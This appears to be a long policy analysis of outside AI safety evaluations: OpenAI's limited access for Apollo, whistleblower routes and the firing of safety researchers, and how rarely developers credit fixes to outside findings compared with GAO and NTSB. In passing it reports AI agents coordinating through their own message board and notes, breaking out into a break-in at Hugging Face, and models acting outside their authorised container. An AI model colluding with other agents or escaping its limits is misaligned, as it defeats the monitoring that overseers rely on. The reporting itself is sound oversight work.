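Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

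Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen was also disappointed at what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted on safety and not merely talked about it.

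The dispute is partly about the wording of OpenAI's announcement, which offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) for the first stage. The word "selected" lets OpenAI decide how much to show, and Chen's reference to initial access suggests more might follow. But OpenAI promised "models" in the plural, which is hard to reconcile with access to only part of one model's training.

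Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo had agreed to examine. This is probably right if Meinke described the access accurately, because one of those claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and training records from a single model can't establish that.

Like METR's hurried test of o3, a narrow assessment proves little if it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of ten training stages rewards subversion, and each stage is equally likely to be the one. If Apollo examines one stage thoroughly and finds nothing, the chance that another stage rewards subversion is still about 47%.

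Chen's objection deserves some sympathy, because developers may hesitate to invite evaluators who criticise them publicly during a negotiation. But Apollo has only four months. If it had saved the complaint for its final report, readers would have understood the limits of its work, but OpenAI could no longer have changed those limits. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits publicly, and an evaluator without a veto has few other ways to press for more access.

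OpenAI also has a political reason to settle the dispute. Faisal noted that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can stay safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. OpenAI will find that argument harder to make to legislators if Apollo reports after its four months that it couldn't answer its main questions.

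## Dissent that goes to lawmakers, regulators and the public

Apollo could complain about OpenAI on social media because its agreement let it say publicly what it could not assess. Employees, and evaluators with stricter agreements, need other lawful ways to raise concerns outside the company, and until recently they had very few.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, left without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

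Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to encourage open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They also wanted an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees would have to use that channel first, but should be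 free to warn the public if none existed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. That was a fair description, but confidentiality agreements were partly to blame, because an employee who gives details may break a contract.

Companies met some of these requests. OpenAI set up a safety hotline for employees, and Anthropic stopped including non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how employees were using the hotline and how OpenAI followed up on reports, according to CapEdge. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the SEC, and five senators demanded information about its safety work, Whistleblower Network News reported.

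None of this guaranteed that an employee could safely use an internal route. OpenAI had fired two researchers that April for allegedly leaking information, though Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what they had leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later gave a different explanation, which Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later fired him, and he said the company told him he would have kept his job if not for the memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

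### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from forbidding or punishing warnings by some employees to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

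Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must give officers and directors the reports and the company's responses, but a director accused in a report doesn't receive that report. These requirements come closer to a duty to respond than anything in Transluce's published terms with OpenAI.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal acts, and launching a model with a weak safeguard may be legal. Early versions of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed them, so these provisions don't protect outside evaluators from METR or Apollo.

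The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to an AI model provider. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and suppliers' staff. It probably covers outside evaluators too, because it applies to anyone who learns of a breach through their work. But an evaluator in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce a European right against an American company.

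An older route is to report to the SEC, whose rules forbid anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law. The rules protect evaluators as well as employees, but an evaluator would need evidence that the company had misled investors, for example by claiming that a safeguard worked when it knew it did not.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and would protect warnings about a substantial danger to public safety even if nobody had broken a law. It is less clear whether an evaluator who takes no payment counts as a contractor. METR and Transluce refuse developers' money, and it would be perverse if they lost legal protection for that reason.

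| Route | Who hears the warning | Employees | Contractors and outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, or an insider who can investigate | Only those who work on serious risks | Not covered |
| SB 53's anonymous channel | The company, including its directors | Only those who work on serious risks | No right to use it |
| EU reporting tool | AI Office | Covered | Contractors covered, evaluators probably |
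| SEC | SEC staff | Covered for breaches of securities law | Can report despite a confidentiality agreement |
| Grassley's bill | Regulators, Congress or the employer | Would be covered | Contractors would be, unpaid evaluators perhaps |

None of the American rules in the table protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's separate investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

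OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

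Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

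The three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

More details came out later in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs. OpenAI had some reason to worry about its secrets,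 since the dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired the three and that its stated reason was how they handled information. They disagree about whether any of that information was confidential, and neither side has published it. The disappearing messages don't settle this, because many people use them out of habit, but they also erase the record that could have cleared the researchers. Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR, so OpenAI may have had different reasons for firing different people.

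SB 53 might not have helped them much. All three may well count as employees who deal with serious risks, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. To use it, they would have to show that OpenAI had punished them for something they told their superiors or the authorities. A court case would at least force OpenAI to explain its reasons.

Employees assigned to work with an evaluator need written guidance on what they can share, and the evaluator should have a copy. This could have prevented part of the dispute. Under the November pilots, OpenAI approves the employees whom Apollo can talk to freely. That makes it clearer who may talk to Apollo, but it doesn't clarify what they can share.

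On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by November 13.

### Evaluators' findings in Congress

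Published findings can reach legislators without anyone breaching confidentiality. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on August 26, 2026, and Casar cited it in a follow-up letter to OpenAI. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) drew on "outside audits" in a letter to Altman about OpenAI's agents setting up their own message board to coordinate. Reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures also troubled him. METR's account of its limited access would have been useful to him, because a senator can ask a company why it refused something only if someone has recorded the refusal.

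Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer their letters, though. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has taken a more direct route and testified to the Senate. Testimony suits technical evidence because senators can ask what a result means and the answers go on the public record. But an evaluator that testifies voluntarily still has to respect its contracts. OpenAI's 2025 terms made an exception for disclosures required by law, so a committee that wanted an evaluator's unpublished findings would probably have to issue a subpoena. Evaluators might quietly welcome one, because it would let them answer without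 breaking an agreement.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's report of November 5, 2026 on Anthropic's AI-accelerated research had a more visible effect than most evaluations. AI that builds more powerful AI on its own was already a prominent worry. A paper on this danger, published in late September, had an unusual list of contributors that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. METR's report added evidence about what was happening inside one company. NPR linked to calls for new regulation from Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI laws.

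California's officials recommended mandatory independent testing less than two weeks after METR's report. They had probably been preparing their proposals for much longer, so METR can't take much credit for them. The report didn't require Anthropic to do anything, but it gave legislators a description of a specific practice at a named company, which is easier to regulate than a general fear.

### What going outside can cost

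Warnings without such evidence can also get attention. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Within days, lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that one House Democrat said Congress should act "with urgency". The following month, Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills.

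Alarm can also produce a backlash. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" before the company's stock market listing and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Listeners who suspect a commercial motive may discount later warnings too, even from people with nothing to sell. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing their uncertainty along with their results, though headlines may still leave it out. METR did this when it gave three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and trusted none of them.

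An evaluator that speaks out may also lose access. Suppose it tests five of a developer's models each year, and each test has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault that the developer then fixes. If the evaluator loses access for two years after complaining publicly, it gives up two such repairs on average. The complaint is worth making only if it prevents more harm than those repairs would have. But if every evaluator stays quiet for this reason, developers can safely ignore their findings, and access becomes less valuable.

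The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, so it did not end that work. The fear of restrictions looks better founded, since the new assessments were narrower than Altman had promised, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for limiting them.

Leaked secrets can also do real harm. An employee who removes sensitive details before sharing a document, as Balesni reportedly did, may misjudge which details matter to a competitor or an attacker. The company could make the opposite mistake and treat an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. A reviewer outside the project that both sides accept would be better placed to decide than either.

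Colleagues may also stop talking. Wang told OpenAI's remaining staff that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, they "could be next". The dismissals could silence staff even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees don't know what the grounds were. Leaks can also silence people, because engineers who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper may put fewer doubts in writing, which would leave evaluators less to find.

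### Warnings that stayed inside

The Hugging Face break-in shows the danger of keeping a concern inside the company. Months beforehand, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' October letter, which cited The New York Times. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

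Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) cites Fortune reporting that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months. On the day of the House letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI built them after learning what had happened. Still, 30 hours would have been plenty of time for someone to stop the agents.

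An outside recipient might not have acted on the employees' warning either. In spring 2026, California's attorney general would have received a general concern about monitoring, with no incident to investigate. METR could have understood the problem better and asked OpenAI for the monitoring records, but the employees would have had no legal protection for telling METR.

SB 53's anonymous channel might have worked better, if the two employees' jobs qualified them to use it. OpenAI would have had to show directors the warning and its response within about three months. A director could then have asked why shipping on time justified monitoring the models less. But that duty applies only to reports made through the channel. As with NASA's formal dissent, raising a concern in an ordinary meeting does not start the process.

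## How often AI developers respond to outside findings

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute broke them. This one case shows that outside findings can change a product, but not how often they do.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often AI developers respond to outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports, dated from March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

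Most of these findings didn't call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them down to 211. Each was an adverse result from testing or observation and concerned a model or developer that readers could identify. Each also described a possible safety hazard by the standards of frontier developers' own public safety frameworks, so developers can't easily object that the researchers invented the risks.

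The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings also met them. Without such criteria, the researchers might have been tempted to call a finding serious because a company had ignored it.

They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response, meaning a mitigation such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%).

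Policymakers did not respond much either. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%) and binding action in only one case. A senator's letter citing an evaluation, like Richard Blumenthal's to OpenAI, brings a finding some political attention but doesn't require the company to act.

Casper also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and the Belfer Center study likewise recommends formal rules on access, response and follow-up. The numbers depend heavily on what counts as a response, but not on whether one agrees with that recommendation.

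### What a missing response can mean

A developer might retrain its model to block a jailbreak that an academic published, but mention only "improved safeguards" in the release notes. The study would count this as no response, although users are safer. The 86% therefore measures how often companies fail to account publicly for a finding, which can happen even when they have fixed the problem.

Developers may have acted on anywhere from about 14% to 100% of the findings. If they quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share would be 57%.

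A developer may also have had no chance to respond. Academics can publish a finding without sending it to the developer, and a developer can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A finding from August 2026 was at most a few months old when the study came out.

Other omissions could make the record look better than it is. The study covers only published reports, and evaluators may never publish the findings that a developer most wants to keep private. Brundage and colleagues warned that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether negative findings were softened or withheld. Outsiders don't know that some assessments took place.

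A documented response may not fix the problem, either. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 would probably meet the study's definition, although the institute never confirmed that they worked. An evaluator would want to know whether a fix passed a retest, but the definition doesn't require it to.

Public credit helps an evaluator's reputation, but it is also how the evaluator learns that there is a fix to retest and how other developers learn that they may have the same fault. A company that fixes everything silently may be making its own model safer, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that fixes nothing.

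### Fixes that followed outside tests

The clearest documented examples come from OpenAI, which updated GPT-5.5 after the institute and other outside experts found jailbreaks. Outsiders have also changed how OpenAI tests. Reviewers of its risk estimates for the gpt-oss models pointed out gaps relevant to the release decision, and OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it addressed them. This may have been more valuable than fixing a single jailbreak, because a better method can improve many later tests. But it would be harder to count as a mitigation, since the model itself did not necessarily change.

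These examples all come from work that OpenAI invited or cooperated with, and most concern jailbreaks. A jailbreak is easy to demonstrate, and developers can usually block it without giving up much else. Fixing a company's poor monitoring of its internal models may require new staff or slower research. Developers might therefore respond to findings about jailbreaks more often than to findings about monitoring, even if both reached the same people.

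### Advisers whose recipients must answer

Government bodies have tracked responses to their advice for much longer. Two of them, GAO and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), can't force anyone to follow their recommendations. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent future ones.

U.S. law requires officials to respond to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing. The Secretary can adopt all or part of it or refuse, but has to give reasons for a refusal. Section 720 of Title 31 gives the head of an agency 180 days to tell Congress what the agency has done or plans to do about a GAO recommendation.

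The NTSB then judges whether the reply is acceptable. *Title 49 Transportation* requires it to send Congress a yearly list of the recommendations to the Secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, with any explanation they gave. An agency can refuse a recommendation, but Congress will see any reasons it gave alongside the NTSB's. None of the AI laws and agreements described earlier gives an outside evaluator a right to this kind of reply.

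GAO also follows up on its recommendations, generally checking each one at least once a year and posting its status in a public database. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, it sent 31 letters that year to heads of departments and agencies about the recommendations it considered most important.

Agencies had implemented 77% of GAO's recommendations after five years, just short of its 80% target. The previous year's figure was 70%, but GAO had measured it after only four years. GAO's historical data suggest that an extra year typically adds about four percentage points, so more than half of the apparent improvement probably came from the change in method.

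Even five years can be too short to tell whether an outside recommendation will be adopted. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student-loan borrowers, partly because people in the Pacific time zone had trouble getting through. The Department of Education adopted a standard in October 2024.

Congress can also act directly on GAO's work. GAO told congressional staff in July 2024 that construction delays cast doubt on the Navy's plan to buy a seventh frigate. Congress later cut about $1 billion, the cost of one ship, from the Navy's request. The Belfer Center researchers found only one binding action of this kind for AI.

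### One agency, two success rates

In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. This 90% success rate looks even better than GAO's record, but it excludes open recommendations, and those that nobody has acted on can stay open for years.

The NTSB closed 36 recommendations to Department of Transportation agencies and the Coast Guard as acceptable and seven as unacceptable, a success rate of 84%. That rate is clearly too high, because it excludes another 197 recommendations that were still open at the end of the year with replies the NTSB considered unacceptable. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 15%. That figure is too low, because it compares one year's successes with a backlog built up over many years and leaves out open recommendations on which agencies are making acceptable progress.

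The Federal Railroad Administration scored five out of five on closed recommendations in 2025, but it also had 38 open recommendations with unacceptable replies. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's calculation that the agency had acted on only five of 81 recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

A duty to respond can thus produce many replies but little action. In January 2026 the NTSB made 50 recommendations after a collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner killed 67 people near Washington. Six months later, the NTSB (2026) complained that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" behind the accident. However, the Secretary of Transportation had acted immediately on the urgent recommendations the NTSB made earlier, during the investigation.

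The NTSB also records "safety actions", which are changes that organisations make without waiting for a formal recommendation, and it counted 356 in 2025. After a light rail vehicle overshot its stopping point in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the local transit authority worked with investigators to install automatic braking devices there. It also cut approach speeds at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 miles per hour. A count of formal recommendations would not include these changes. AI developers probably make similar informal changes, but nobody keeps a register of them.

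### Why 14% and 77% are not comparable

| Source | What counts as success | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center | A mitigation that the company publicly credits to the finding | Up to the study's completion in 2026 | 25 of 179 (14%) |
| GAO | An agency implements a recommendation | Five years | 77% |
| NTSB | The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable | No limit | 113 of 125 closed in 2025 (90%) |

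These figures do not show that federal agencies are five times as responsive as AI developers, because none of the findings in the Belfer Center study is old enough to enter GAO's five-year measure. Waiting longer would not make the figures comparable, since developers will have replaced most of the models long before five years are up.

GAO and the NTSB also count recommendations, whereas the AI study counts findings. A recommendation such as "Install a braking device at this station" specifies an action that an inspector can later verify. There may be no known remedy for a finding such as "This model can deceive its users." Advisers can also raise their success rate by recommending what recipients are likely to accept.

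GAO and the NTSB examine what the recipient has done and decide for themselves whether it is enough. GAO staff must also document that the agency's work helped cause a change before GAO takes credit for the benefit. The AI study, by contrast, counts a response only if the company chose to publicise it and name its source.

Smaller choices about what to count also change the results. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* counts 72% of the agency's proposals on duplicated federal programmes since 2011 as fully addressed, or 77% if it includes those that agencies or Congress have partly addressed. The NTSB's annual report lists 302 recommendations issued in 2025, apparently counting a recommendation once for each recipient. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page counts each recommendation only once and lists 131.

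Silent fixes could account for the whole gap between AI developers and federal agencies only if developers made more than four for every one they publicly credited to outsiders. To match GAO's 77%, developers would have to have acted on 138 of the 179 significant findings. They credited outsiders for 25 mitigations, which leaves 113 made without credit. That is possible, especially for jailbreaks, which companies have reason not to describe. It seems less likely for findings about training or internal monitoring, where the fixes are bigger and developers have more to gain from announcing them. The true rate is probably well above 14%, but there is no good reason to assume it is as high as GAO's.

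### Separating the reporting line from the severity of the finding

Even with a perfect count of fixes, we could not tell whether reporting lines cause them. Evaluators tend to send their most serious findings to the most powerful people, and developers may be more likely to fix serious faults regardless of who hears about them.

In the following made-up example, developers fix 80% of severe faults and 20% of minor ones, whether or not the board knows about them.

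| Type of fault | Fixed when the board was told | Fixed when only staff were told |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Minor | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| All faults | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Telling the board did not change the rate of fixes, although the bottom row alone suggests that it nearly tripled the rate. The bias can also make the board look ineffective if evaluators go to it only after staff have refused to fix something, because the board then receives the problems that are hardest to get fixed. GAO's letters to agency heads raise the same difficulty, because GAO chooses important recommendations that agencies have not yet implemented.

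A randomised trial would be the best way to test whether developers respond more often when findings also go straight to a board committee. Independent experts would first rate each finding's severity and the cost of fixing it. Within each group of similar findings, a random half would go to the developer's staff and the committee at once, and the other half would go to staff alone for the first 30 days. Reviewers who didn't know which route a finding had taken would then check whether the developer had replied, whether it had made a change, and whether the fault was still there on a retest.

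Nobody should keep a dangerous finding from a board for the sake of an experiment, so the most serious findings would go to the committee at once and be left out of the trial. The trial could still measure how a reporting line affects the many findings of moderate severity, but not the most serious ones.

If developers fix 40% of faults when only staff know about them, the trial would also need about 97 findings in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The total, 194, is more than the number of significant findings the Belfer Center researchers collected from three and a half years of published reports. Several developers would have to take part, or evaluators would have to include less serious faults.

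The two halves could also influence each other, because staff who know that any finding might go to the board may start fixing all of them faster. That would be good for safety but would hide the effect of the direct line. Developers could avoid this by introducing the line at different times, in random order, so that researchers could compare developers that had it with those that didn't yet. With only a handful of frontier developers, though, one unusual company could distort the result. OpenAI's November 2026 pilots can't provide this comparison on their own, because OpenAI chose when to start them and was under unusual public scrutiny at the time.

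A shared record of responses would be an easier first step. Developers could build it from the follow-up reports that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which could also list the person responsible for each fix and the deadline. If evaluators added a severity rating and the result of any retest, researchers could compare similar findings reported through different channels. They could also count a fix when a retest confirmed it, whether or not the developer had credited anyone.
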